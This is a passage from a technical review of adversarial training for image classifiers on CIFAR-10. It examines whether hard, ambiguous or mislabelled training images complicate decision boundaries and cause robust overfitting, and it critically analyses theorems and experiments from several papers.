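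The theorem doesn't apply to the mislabelled image, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its factor is already 0.98 without an attack, so it can hardly rise. The attack slightly reduces its difference from the easy image, from 0.96 to 0.95. Perturbation therefore adds almost nothing to the initial pull of a confidently misclassified image. But the pull lasts longer, because it fades only when the whole ball, not just the image at its centre, is on the labelled side of the boundary.

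A stronger pull also doesn't always change where the boundary ends up. Liu and colleagues study a linear classifier with balls defined by Euclidean (L2) distance. They prove that if a flat boundary can separate all the balls, adversarial training converges to the direction with the largest margin, as earlier work had found for ordinary training. In both cases, the images closest to the boundary, which are the hardest, determine that direction.

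Liu and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained on hard images has a higher robust error than one trained on easy images, and that the difference grows with ε. But in this model the direction of the boundary doesn't depend on ε, so the difference grows because the attack at test time is stronger. Suppose test images lie on average 2.7 standard deviations from the boundary of the classifier trained on easy images, and 1.5 from the boundary of the one trained on hard images. Without an attack, the classifiers' error rates are 0.3% and 6.7%. An attack that moves every image by one standard deviation raises them to 4.5% and 30.9%.

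### Enclosing a ball in another class's region

A linear boundary cannot surround a single image, so these theorems don't cover how a network fits a cat labelled "dog" among thousands of correctly labelled cats. To fit that label, the network must detect a feature of the image that the other cats lack, and must still detect it under any perturbation within the epsilon-ball.

Suppose a cat image mislabelled "dog" differs from similar cat images by about 5 levels at each of its 3,072 pixel values, in a pattern that no other image shares. An ordinary network could add up these differences, which come to about 15,360 levels, and learn to answer "dog" when the sum is high. This would barely affect other images, whose differences would mostly cancel out. But an attack can change each value by 8 levels against the pattern, which lowers the sum by 24,576, to about −9,216.

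To fit the ball, the network could use a larger difference, such as a bright patch of 500 values that are each 40 levels higher than in similar cat images. These differences add up to 20,000 levels, and the attack can remove only 4,000. A larger difference always exists, since the mislabelled cat differs from each correctly labelled cat by at least 54 levels in at least one value. But other cat photographs may also contain a bright patch, and the network's confidence on them may then fall. Fitting a ball could therefore worsen predictions for images outside it, even though the balls are far apart.

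Lee and colleagues describe a simpler version of the same idea. In their linear model, ordinary images share a feature that survives attack. Hard images lack it, but during training they have a "memorisation feature" that also survives. Ordinary images have a value of zero for this second feature. With m ordinary and n hard training images, adversarial training gives the two features weights of

w_shared = m / √(m² + n²) and w_memorised = n / √(m² + n²)

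The shared feature has a weight of 0.97 with 40,000 ordinary and 10,000 hard images, and 1 with no hard images. Lee and colleagues prove that both clean and robust accuracy on ordinary images fall as n increases.

The predicted fall in robust accuracy is small, and the proof requires the classifier to have a non-zero constant term b, which matters more as the weight on the shared feature shrinks. If b is zero, the hard images do not affect accuracy on ordinary ones. If b is 0.5 and the shared feature averages one standard deviation on the correct side after an attack, adding the 10,000 hard images lowers robust accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The bright-patch problem also cannot arise in this model, because its ordinary images never contain the memorised feature.

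Lee and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels more directly by giving random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images and training a network adversarially on the result. If the labels were drawn evenly from the ten classes, about 4,500 would differ from the originals, more than ten times the estimated number of errors in the whole training set. Robust accuracy stayed close to that of a network trained on the original labels, while clean accuracy fell. Randomising the labels of the 5,000 easiest images lowered both.

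This is evidence against the idea that wrong labels on hard images are especially damaging to robustness, since the network had to enclose thousands more wrongly labelled balls and was about as robust as before. However, the experiment compares hard images with wrong labels to the same images with mostly correct ones. Hard samples could still be harmful if they distort the boundary equally under either label, because changing the label would then make no difference.

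### A lower bound on steepness

For networks in general, Liu and colleagues prove a minimum on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with outputs between these values. For a network with many parameters, the bound is approximately

Lip(f) ≥ (γ / 128) · √( nm / (b c log(4WJ/γ)) ), where γ = σ² + h² − C

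Here n is the number of training images, m the number of pixel values and b the number of parameters. The constant c describes how the data are spread, W limits the size of the parameter space, and J limits how much a change in parameters can alter the output. The bound holds with high probability when γ is positive.

The three terms in γ link the bound to hard samples. C is the mean squared error on the attacked training images, so γ grows as the network fits them better. σ² is the variance of the label for a given image, averaged over the data. If a fraction p of an image's labels would be +1, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the labels agree, 0.04 if 1% of them are wrong and 1 for an even split. Under the theorem, ambiguous and mislabelled images therefore count as hard, but atypical images whose label everyone agrees on, such as a hairless cat, do not.

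The remaining term, h, is how far the output can move both up and down within a training ball. It is the smallest such value over all the balls and all networks that fit the data at least as well. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bound rises with ε, because the output can vary more within a larger ball. But their definitions limit this effect. If the output for an image labelled +1 can rise by h without exceeding 1, it must start at 1 − h or lower, so it can also fall to 1 − 2h or lower. The squared error at the worst point is therefore at least 4h², so h² cannot exceed C/4.

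Therefore γ is at most σ² − ¾C. As the network approaches a perfect fit on the balls, C goes to zero and the bound approaches the label variance σ², whatever the size of ε. The theorem supports the claim that fitting uncertain labels requires a steep function, but it gives little reason to think that fitting them throughout a ball requires a steeper one.

The guaranteed slope is also tiny. With 10,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, ten million parameters, and γ, c and the logarithm all set to 1, it is about 0.014.

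Liu and colleagues adversarially trained separate 18-layer networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, then estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. The values are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

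The estimate for the hardest images is 12 times that for the easiest at a radius of 2/255 and 39 times at 8/255, as expected if larger balls make hard samples more disruptive. The pattern is weaker with balls defined by total distance, where the ratio rises from 18 to 22 and then falls to 20 as the radius grows from 0.5 to 1. When Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images, the estimate was close to that for the easiest images early in training and close to that for the hardest later on.

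These figures are estimates of upper bounds, because computing the exact constant for a network of this size is infeasible. Such bounds typically multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. If three layers can each stretch some difference tenfold, the bound is 1,000, even if the three layers never all stretch the same difference tenfold. A network with a higher upper bound is therefore not necessarily steeper. The averages are over repeated runs of the estimation method, which reflect its randomness but not how much the values would vary between trained networks.

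The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale of a network's class scores, not just on the shape of the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger but leaves every prediction, and so the boundary, unchanged. A network that has to fit difficult images with high confidence may therefore have a larger constant simply because it produces larger scores.

The theorem also doesn't clearly explain the estimates. In the theorem, steepness comes from label variance, but by the earlier estimate at least 96% of the 10,000 hardest images have correct labels. Some of these are ambiguous, but many may only be unusual.

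### Complex boundaries without wrong labels

A robust boundary may have to be complicated even when every label is correct. Suppose points in a plane alternate between class A, at height 0.5, and class B, at height −0.5, with each point 4 units to the right of the last. A horizontal line at height zero separates the classes. Squares that extend 1 unit in every direction from each point don't overlap, but the line cuts through all of them. A boundary that avoids the squares has to pass below the A squares and above the B squares, so it weaves up and down along the whole row.

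Researchers often use this kind of picture to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. According to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025), the usual view is that adversarial training produces overly complex boundaries, mainly because networks do not learn hard adversarial samples well enough. In the plane example, the boundary becomes more complex without any such samples. If CIFAR-10 resembles it, adversarial training would still produce a more complex boundary than ordinary training needs, even if every mislabelled, ambiguous and atypical image were removed.

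This weakens the case against hard samples but does not refute it. A mislabelled A point in the middle of a group of B points would need a separate island in addition to the weaving line. Comparing ordinary and adversarial training cannot show how much the islands add, because the weaving and the islands would both appear.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, came closer to isolating the effect of the epsilon-balls. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and defined boundary samples as correctly classified training images that an attack of 0.8/255 could push into another class. When they reduced the training perturbation for these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or zero, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation for the other images made the network much less robust.

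Full-size balls around these near-boundary images therefore seem to lower clean accuracy somewhat while adding almost no robustness. Wang and colleagues argue that such balls create fragmented regions that complicate the boundary, but they illustrate these fragments with a drawing. If the fragments seriously harmed robustness, shrinking the balls should also have raised robust accuracy. Too few images may have met the strict definition for the change to matter either way.

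The experiment also provides little evidence about mislabelled images, because Wang and colleagues trained on misclassified images without perturbing them, even in the baseline. If a cat was labelled "dog" and the network still classified it as a cat, the network trained on that image but did not have to fit the epsilon-ball around it.

### Too little learning or too much

Wang and Liu argue that networks learn hard adversarial samples too much, rather than too little. By hard adversarial samples they mean attacked images that still fool the network after adversarial training. Their main evidence comes from test images, not from the hard training samples that Azizmalayeri and colleagues want to remove.

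They measured the mean squared difference between the network's class scores for each image before and after an attack. In an ordinarily trained network tested with random noise, the scores changed more for the images it got wrong than for those it got right. A network trained on random noise showed the same pattern. In an adversarially trained network under a twenty-step PGD attack, the scores changed less for the images the attack succeeded on than for those it failed on. Wang and Liu found similar results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with other networks.

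One interpretation of a small change in the network's output under attack is that the network has already learned to treat the clean and attacked versions of an image alike. On this interpretation, training it further to give both versions identical scores makes it ignore the perturbation, which should have helped it place the decision boundary. The boundary then ends up too close to these images.

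A simpler explanation is that these images were already close to the boundary. If an image's two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.8, a change of 0.3 in one of them can change the prediction. If they are 6 and 1, the scores can change by much more without changing the prediction. Sorting images by whether the attack succeeded would then put many images with small changes among the failures, even if the network had learned them badly. The measurement is compatible with both too much learning and a small initial margin.

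Wang and Liu's remedy, Robust Perception Adversarial Training, adds a penalty to the usual loss. It encourages the scores to change at a constant rate between the clean image x and the attacked image x′:

penalty = MSE( (z(x̃) − z(x)) / α , (z(x′) − z(x̃)) / (1 − α) ), where x̃ = x + α(x′ − x)

z is the vector of class scores and α is normally 0.5, so x̃ is the midpoint. Suppose the score for "cat" is 4 on the clean image and 2 on the attacked one. A midpoint score of 3 gives no penalty. A midpoint score of 3.8 gives rates of change of −0.4 and −3.6, so the squared difference for that class is 10.24. The penalty therefore discourages scores that stay flat and then drop suddenly.

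The method penalises uneven change, but scores that don't change at all receive no penalty because both rates are zero. It therefore doesn't prevent the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu blame. It also applies to every training image, not just hard ones.

In standard adversarial training of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 48.00%, averaged over three runs. Results with other training methods were mixed. With TRADES, which adds a separate term for the difference between clean and attacked predictions, robust accuracy fell from 47.62% to 47.47%. With MART, which treats misclassified images differently, clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44%. Smoother scores seem to help somewhat, but these results don't show whether the network had learned the hard images too little, too much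 or about right.

### How directly researchers have measured tangling

"Tangled" could refer to how often the predicted class changes along a line between two images of the same class, how far the region around a mislabelled image extends beyond its ball, or how much the margins of similar, correctly labelled images shrink. Each of these can be measured, and a boundary can be tangled in one sense but not the others. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, has very many separate regions but leaves a margin of at least 27 levels around every training image.

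The evidence that hard samples complicate the decision boundary is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues estimate upper limits on steepness, Wang and Liu infer the boundary's shape from changes in class scores, and Wang and colleagues infer it from accuracy. Each result could also have other explanations, such as larger scores, small initial margins or a boundary that would be complicated even without hard samples.

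A direct test would compare networks trained with and without the same hard images, as in Feldman and Zhang's study of memorisation, but with adversarial training. Comparing the two groups' margins on test images similar to the hard ones would show whether fitting the balls had moved the boundary towards those test images. Similarity would have to be judged by content or by the network's features, since hardly any two images are close in pixel distance. Repeating the comparison with ε set to zero would separate the effect of the ball from that of fitting the image itself.

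## Hard samples and overfitting in adversarial training

Researchers have often tracked robust accuracy while a network fits hard samples, but they have seldom measured how those samples change the decision boundary. Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. It begins at about the time the network starts to fit the hardest images, while its accuracy on attacked training images is still rising. This timing alone does not show that fitting the hardest images causes robust overfitting.

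### The size of the decline

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255 and attacked it with ten-step PGD. Its robust error, the share of attacked test images it misclassified, rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate to 51.4% by the end of training. The increase was smaller when perturbations were limited by L2 distance. At a radius of 128/255, robust error was 28.4% with early stopping, which keeps the network from when robust error was near its lowest, and 31.1% without it.

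Rice and colleagues also tried several forms of regularisation and data augmentation, but none alone improved much on early stopping. Their early-stopped network roughly matched the 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES, so comparing two methods can be misleading if only one was stopped early.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) reports similar declines under AutoAttack, so the effect is not specific to PGD. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy when robust accuracy peaked and at the end of training.

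| Network and method | Robust, peak | Robust, end | Clean, peak | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, PGD | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| VGG-19, PGD | 42.21% | 39.12% | 73.95% | 80.45% |
| Wide 34-layer ResNet, PGD | 52.29% | 46.04% | 86.57% | 86.75% |
| 18-layer ResNet, TRADES | 48.50% | 45.53% | 82.79% | 82.68% |

Accuracy on clean (unaltered) photographs rose or hardly changed in all four cases. What the network learned late in training therefore did not make it worse at recognising them, but was unreliable under attack.

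### Training only on easy or only on hard images

Liu and colleagues also compared robust overfitting in networks trained for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 per class, that were either the easiest, the hardest or chosen at random. They tested every network on the full test set. The network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, while the one trained on random images did. The network trained on the hardest images overfitted even more and failed to become robust, and a further check indicated that poor optimisation was not the reason. The overfitting was more severe at larger epsilon values.

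Neither ordinary training nor training with FGSM, a one-step attack, produced severe overfitting in these experiments. However, one-step training does not always prevent it. When Dong and colleagues used FGSM on the full training set, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 41.96% to 35.39%.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a wider 28-layer network. They report the following clean test accuracies after training on 10,000 images.

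| Training images | Ordinary training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 78.46% | 75.66% | 69.65% | 61.63% |
| Hardest | 77.60% | 45.47% | 32.17% | 19.92% |

In ordinary training, the hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest. But in adversarial training with an epsilon of 8/255, a network trained on the hardest images classified only 19.92% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 8.68%, compared with 39.56% for the network trained on the easiest images. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on hard images alone is infeasible.

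The network could score 8.68%, below the 10% expected from guessing, without having learned anything perverse. An attack can easily push accuracy below 10% when a network's answers depend even weakly on the image, whereas a network that always answers "frog" gets 10% with or without an attack because its answer never changes.

The comparison between ordinary and adversarial training may also use different images for each method. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues chose the hard and easy images separately for each. If they did so here, the first column describes images that were hard for ordinary training, and the last column describes images that were hard for adversarial training.

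A set of images can be useless on its own without being harmful in a larger set. The hardest images are more varied than the easiest, so 1,000 per class may be too few for the network to learn a pattern that survives attack. Adding the same images to 40,000 easier ones might still help. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on progressively larger sets, starting with the easiest images and adding harder ones. The larger sets improved robustness, but only with early stopping. They conclude that hard images can benefit adversarial training if they are used adaptively.

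Training on only the easiest images avoided overfitting but gave lower robust accuracy. Lee and colleagues' network reached 51.80% robust accuracy when trained on all 50,000 images, about 12 points more than when trained on the easiest 10,000.

### Which images the network fits as robustness falls

Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset of 50,000 images, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty, and tracked each group's average loss on attacked images. Early in training, the loss of the easiest group fell fastest. Later, the losses of harder groups fell fastest, while robust test error rose. Similarly, the network's internal features were large for easy images from early on, and those for hard images caught up in size late in training.

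Lee and colleagues saw the same sequence when they cut the learning rate at epoch 100. Robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest training images did not change. The rise and the fall were both steeper at larger values of epsilon. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly after the cut.

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, and they repeat the conclusion in their abstract for the 2025 ICML conference. But the ranking alone would produce part of this pattern. It uses each image's average loss over all of training, so the hardest group is mostly images the network fits late or never. Any damage late in training will therefore coincide with the fitting of hard images, whether or not that fitting causes it.

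The cut in the learning rate may also contribute to robust overfitting, because it changes how the network learns from every image. But it cannot be the only cause, because Dong and colleagues also observed robust overfitting with a constant learning rate.

Networks in ordinary training also fit their hardest images late, but they lose little accuracy when they do. If hard images cause the decline in adversarial training, the harm must therefore depend on having to fit the whole epsilon-ball around each image. Removing the hard images raised robust accuracy in several of Lee and colleagues' experiments, which is stronger evidence that these images contribute to the decline.

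### Memorising the hardest images

Lee and colleagues tested whether networks memorise hard images by training one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images. On those 5,000 images, the first network reached up to 100% robust accuracy and the second about 0%. When they repeated the test with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified many of them correctly under attack.

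By Feldman and Zhang's definition, the hardest images would have a memorisation score close to 1. The first network's result is the more surprising of the two. It shows that adversarial training can fit the balls around even the hardest images almost perfectly.

The 0% is less surprising because Lee and colleagues ranked the images by how often a network had misclassified them during training. A network that has never seen these images is likely to misclassify them too. Removing all 5,000 at once also makes each image look more memorised than removing it alone would, because the images most like it may be missing too.

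The experiment therefore does not distinguish mislabelled images, which should score 0% when held out, from rare images with correct labels. The long-tail argument from ordinary training might still apply to the rare images, if memorising them helps the network resist attacks on similar test images.

### Why some wrong labels stay unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels on some of the training images that adversarially trained networks had misclassified. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' 100% figure and with earlier work by Yinpeng Dong and others, which, as Lee and colleagues describe it, showed that networks can memorise adversarial training images with random labels.

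These results are compatible, because a network that leaves some wrong labels unfitted may still be able to fit them. In a small test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, which used CIFAR-100 images and had no control run, the same network learned 40 of the 50 random labels and failed to learn the other 10.

The number of wrong labels a network fits probably depends first on its training time and learning rate. Lee and colleagues' network fitted few of the 5,000 hardest images before the learning rate fell at epoch 100, but could fit all of them by epoch 200. A network stopped near its peak robust accuracy would leave many of them unfitted. But the number of epochs alone is a poor guide. When Liu and colleagues continued training an already robust network with additional images at a low learning rate, its performance began to decline after only five epochs.

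Overfitting also depends on network capacity. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained 28-layer networks of different widths. Robust test error fell throughout training in a narrow network, but fell and then rose in a medium-width one. A plausible explanation is that the narrow network lacked the capacity to fit the hardest perturbation balls.

The training method can also reduce the pressure to fit a wrong label. TRADES uses the recorded label only for the clean image. Its other loss term compares the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images, so this term can be low for a cat labelled "dog" even when the network calls both versions a cat. This may help explain why, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy fell by 2.97 points with TRADES and by 5.93 points with PGD training.

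Some wrong labels are probably easier to fit than others. Azizmalayeri and colleagues added images from classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, so the training set contained few similar images with a conflicting label. A mislabelled cat image, by contrast, shares the training set with thousands of correctly labelled ones. This difference could explain how one network learned most of its random labels in 50 epochs while others left real label errors unfitted.

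### What the memorisation-feature model assumes

Lee and colleagues explain their results with the linear model described earlier, in which hard images have a "memorisation feature" instead of the feature that ordinary images share. The full model also includes many weak features, and it treats hard training images and hard test images differently. The table gives each feature's average in the direction of the correct label.

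| Feature | Ordinary image | Hard training image | Hard test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | η | 0 | 0 |
| Each weak feature | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorisation | 0 | η | βη |

An attack of size ε can lower each feature's average by ε, where 0 < β < 1 and βη < ε < η. A feature with an average of η still points to the correct class after this reduction, because η − ε is positive, but a feature with an average of βη points to the wrong class, because βη − ε is negative.

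Adversarial training therefore gives no weight to the weak features, but it does give weight to the memorisation feature, which survives attacks on the training images. On a new hard image, the memorisation feature is as weak as the others, so an attack can reverse it.

Lee and colleagues prove that adding hard images to the training set lowers accuracy on ordinary images. They also prove that it raises clean accuracy on hard test images but lowers robust accuracy on them. If hard images are a small enough share of the data, overall clean accuracy rises while overall robust accuracy falls. Dong and colleagues measured a similar pattern late in training.

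However, the fall in robust accuracy on hard test images follows directly from the assumption that the memorisation feature weakens on new images. A hairless cat might instead have an unusual feature that survives attack in both the training and test sets. Memorising that feature would then help the network classify other hairless cats under attack. The model excludes this possibility, so it cannot show that memorising rare images is harmful.

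Lee and colleagues argue that only a memorisation feature can explain their results. If hard images contained features that survive attack, they reason, a network trained on the other 45,000 images should classify some of the held-out ones correctly. If hard images had only weak features, no network could fit them under attack. But a feature found only in a few of the held-out images would produce the same results, because the network could learn it only when some of those images were in the training set.

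In the model, adding hard images to the training set surprisingly does most of its damage on hard test images. The earlier example had 10,000 hard and 40,000 ordinary images and a constant term of 0.5. If η is 2, ε is 1 and β is 0.25, adding the hard images lowers robust accuracy from 50% to 47.3% on hard test images and by less than 0.2 points on ordinary ones. If the test set has the same mix of images, the total loss is about 0.7 points, and hard images account for four fifths of it.

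In the experiment, however, robust accuracy on unseen hard images was already about 0%, so it could hardly fall further. Accuracy on moderately hard test images may have had more room to fall. But much of an observed decline of six to eight points probably comes from images that the network could classify under attack when its robustness peaked, and the model predicts little damage to ordinary images of this kind. The model also describes only the final classifier, so it does not explain why robustness first rises and then falls.

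### Label noise created by the perturbation

Dong and colleagues propose that adversarial training creates label noise even when nobody has mislabelled an image. Suppose 95% of people would call a picture a cat, but only 85% would after an attack changes it slightly. The training algorithm copies the label "cat" from the original image, so the label doesn't reflect the shift in the true distribution of labels.

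They measure the shift with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the other answers in the cat example were all "dog", the distance would be 0.10. Label noise, p_e, is the share of attacked training images whose recorded label differs from a true label drawn at random from the shifted distribution. Their main theorem gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

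p_e ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ_m/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √( log(2/δ) / 2N )

Here q is the data quality, the average probability of the recorded label under the true distribution. L limits how steeply that probability can change between nearby images, σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures, and N is the number of images.

The proof has four steps:

1. An attack moves the image a distance ε in the direction that lowers the probability of the recorded label fastest. The fall is about ε times the slope, minus a correction for curvature.
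2. If the probability is below 1, the image must be some distance from the nearest image where it equals 1 and the slope is zero. The slope grows over that distance, so it is at least (1 − p)σ_m/L for an image with probability p.
3. The recorded label stays the same, so the fall in probability creates a mismatch between recorded and true labels. The total variation distance is at least half the fall.
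4. Averaging over images replaces p with q. The last term allows for chance in a finite training set, and is about 0.006 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

According to Dong and colleagues, the bound shows that noise increases with ε and decreases with data quality. However, the bound rises with ε only until ε = (1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M), then falls because the curvature term grows with ε². Beyond that point, the theorem guarantees a lower minimum level of noise, but the noise itself may not fall.

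The guarantee is also likely to be very weak for photographs. Because σ_m is the smallest curvature in any direction, it is close to zero if the slope hardly changes in even one direction of the 3,072-dimensional space. If everyone agrees on every label, q is 1 and the bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise.

A second theorem covers attacks computed with a trained network. It relies on the network's probabilities being close to the true ones, within a bound that depends on how many balls of about size ε it takes to cover the training images. CIFAR-10 images are so far apart that nearly every image may need its own ball. The bound on the total variation distance would then exceed 4, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1.

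### Which hard samples the noise account fits

The theorem assumes that annotators make no errors, so the recorded label is effectively one viewer's honest answer. This assumption fits ambiguous images well. If 59% of people call a blurred animal a deer and 35% call it a horse, a small change to the image could easily make "horse" the more common answer, but training would still use the label "deer".

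The account does not fit mislabelled images. If a clear picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and only 2% of people would call it a dog, an attack can lower that share by at most 2 percentage points, and the label was already wrong before the attack. The account also predicts little noise for a hairless cat that everyone recognises, unless the attack makes people less sure.

This kind of noise also differs from random mislabelling. Dong and colleagues give an example in which an attack shifts 10% of the true label probability on every copy of a cat image, and they count this as 10% label noise. But every copy is still labelled "cat", and "cat" is still the best answer for each. A network can fit all these labels with one simple rule, so it has no exceptions to memorise. A conflict arises only if the attack gives cats features that the network also needs to recognise dogs.

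Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, which added about 9% ordinary label noise to the dataset. Final robust accuracy was 45.67% with the random labels and 46.07% without them. This is a further difficulty for the view that label noise drives robust overfitting, because adding so much noise should have made a larger difference. Possibly the network was already memorising these images, so their original labels had the same effect as random ones.

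### Testing the noise account

Dong and colleagues tested whether perturbed images cause overfitting even in ordinary training. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked each one once using an adversarially trained network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on these fixed images without further attacks. This network overfitted clearly when the perturbations were fairly large (for example, 16/255), but a network trained on the original images did not.

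As a control, they replaced the attacks with Gaussian noise, which should not systematically move an image towards another class. The network did not overfit, even with a radius of 80/255, chosen to make the test error comparable. So overfitting depends on the direction of the perturbation as well as its size.

An attack can add faint patterns that a network associates with dogs but people do not notice. For the network, those patterns could conflict with the label "cat" even if every viewer still sees a cat. The Gaussian noise control does not distinguish this explanation from one in which the perturbation changes what people see, because both predict overfitting with adversarial perturbations and none with Gaussian noise.

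Human judgements could distinguish between these accounts. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. This supports the idea that attacks sometimes change what an image shows, but the estimate is for test images, and the noise account is about training images. A better test would collect votes on the same training images before and after an attack. If the noise account is correct, votes should shift most on images that people already disagreed about, and the images whose votes shifted should contribute most to overfitting.

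Dong and colleagues also varied epsilon and data quality when training networks on 5,000 images. They measured an image's quality by the probability that a group of adversarially trained networks gave its recorded label. Robust overfitting became weaker as epsilon fell, and also when they selected the highest-quality images. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for easy images, but it cannot show that ambiguity is responsible, because a network may also give a low probability to the label of a rare image that people find clear.

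### Robustness that returns

Robust accuracy can recover if training continues for much longer. Dong and colleagues trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate and found that robust test error fell, rose, and then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In ordinary training, researchers have seen this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, mainly when many labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret robust overfitting as the early part of double descent, and the later fall in error as further evidence of label noise.

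Rice and colleagues had concluded that double descent occurs in adversarially trained networks but does not explain robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training length, since few researchers train for as long as they did. The second fall in test error appeared with several learning-rate schedules, but not when the rate dropped in steps, as it does in most of the experiments above. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very low final rate of the stepped schedule only delays the fall.

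The recovery in robust error is a problem for a simple version of the hard-sample argument. By then, the network has had hundreds more epochs to fit its hardest images. If fitting them permanently damaged the decision boundary, more training should not repair it. The damage may instead depend on how the network fits these images, and later training may find a solution that disturbs other images less. To check this, researchers would need to follow the difficulty groups through all 1,000 epochs.

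### Explanations that do not rely on hard samples

Some explanations of robust overfitting concern the loss landscape rather than particular images. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), earlier work points to two main factors: sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples. In a sharp landscape, small changes to the network's parameters greatly increase its loss. The paper lists early stopping as a partial remedy, along with averaging the parameters over many training steps, which tends to find flatter regions. The two factors may be connected, since a network might need finely balanced parameters to fit a few exceptional images.

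Another explanation is a shortage of data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that learning a robust classifier can require many more labelled examples than learning an ordinary one, even when the data are simple. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network with additional training images for five epochs of standard adversarial training, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.01% to 55.49%. This explanation overlaps with the one based on atypical images, because an image that is rare among 50,000 may resemble many others in a larger dataset. However, adding data would not correct the labels of mislabelled images.

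Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Yu and others that prevents networks from overfitting images with a small loss. This may be compatible with the hard-sample account, because an image's current loss can differ greatly from its average loss over training. A hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it, so a method that limits learning from small-loss images late in training may affect memorised images as well as easy ones.

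*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In standard adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that the network minimises, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. The paper instead bases the attack's objective on the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong class, so that the attack directly optimises for misclassification. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared.

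If the training images and labels were otherwise the same, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that fitting hard samples is enough to cause robust overfitting. But the new objective may also have changed which images the network fitted. If the network still memorised its hardest images without losing robustness, memorisation alone could not be the cause. If it did not fit them, the result supports the hard-sample account.

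## Removing, down-weighting or relabelling hard samples

If fitting hard samples causes robust overfitting, a network that doesn't have to fit them should end up more robust. Researchers have tried removing these images, shrinking their epsilon-balls, reducing their weight in the loss and softening their labels. A rise in robust accuracy doesn't prove that hard samples are the cause, because early stopping also reduces robust overfitting without treating any image differently. The evidence is stronger if the same treatment helps less, or does harm, when applied to other images.

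### Removing a few hundred images

The table gives Azizmalayeri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results after removing different numbers of training images, chosen by either of their two scores.

| Images removed | Clean, CCSP | Robust, CCSP | Clean, Mahalanobis | Robust, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.30% | 48.42% | 84.30% | 48.42% |
| 100 | 84.31% | 49.02% | 83.77% | 49.05% |
| 200 | 82.05% | 47.06% | 81.86% | 43.94% |
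| 300 | 82.67% | 49.52% | 84.15% | 47.32% |
| 400 | 84.13% | 48.72% | 83.64% | 48.85% |
| 500 | 84.49% | 49.74% | 83.77% | 49.78% |
| 600 | 84.10% | 49.03% | 82.89% | 47.75% |

With CCSP, removing 500 images raised robust accuracy by 1.32 percentage points, but removing 200 lowered it by 1.36. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also repeated the training without removing any images, and robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.54 points across those runs. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so the best result, the 1.32-point gain, is only 1.7 standard deviations above the baseline.

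They also picked the best removal count after seeing the results. If removal had no effect, the best of six runs would still be about 0.7 points above average. The average over the six CCSP counts is 48.85%, which is 0.43 points above the baseline. The average over all eight counts for the Mahalanobis score is 48.15%, slightly below the baseline.

The clean accuracies suggest that even these comparisons are too generous. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16 points between repeated runs, so the fall to 82.05% after removing 200 images is 14 standard deviations. But removing the 500 lowest-scoring images, which include those 200, left clean accuracy at 84.49%. Removing 300 more images is unlikely to have repaired so much damage, so the results probably vary more between runs than the reported deviations imply.

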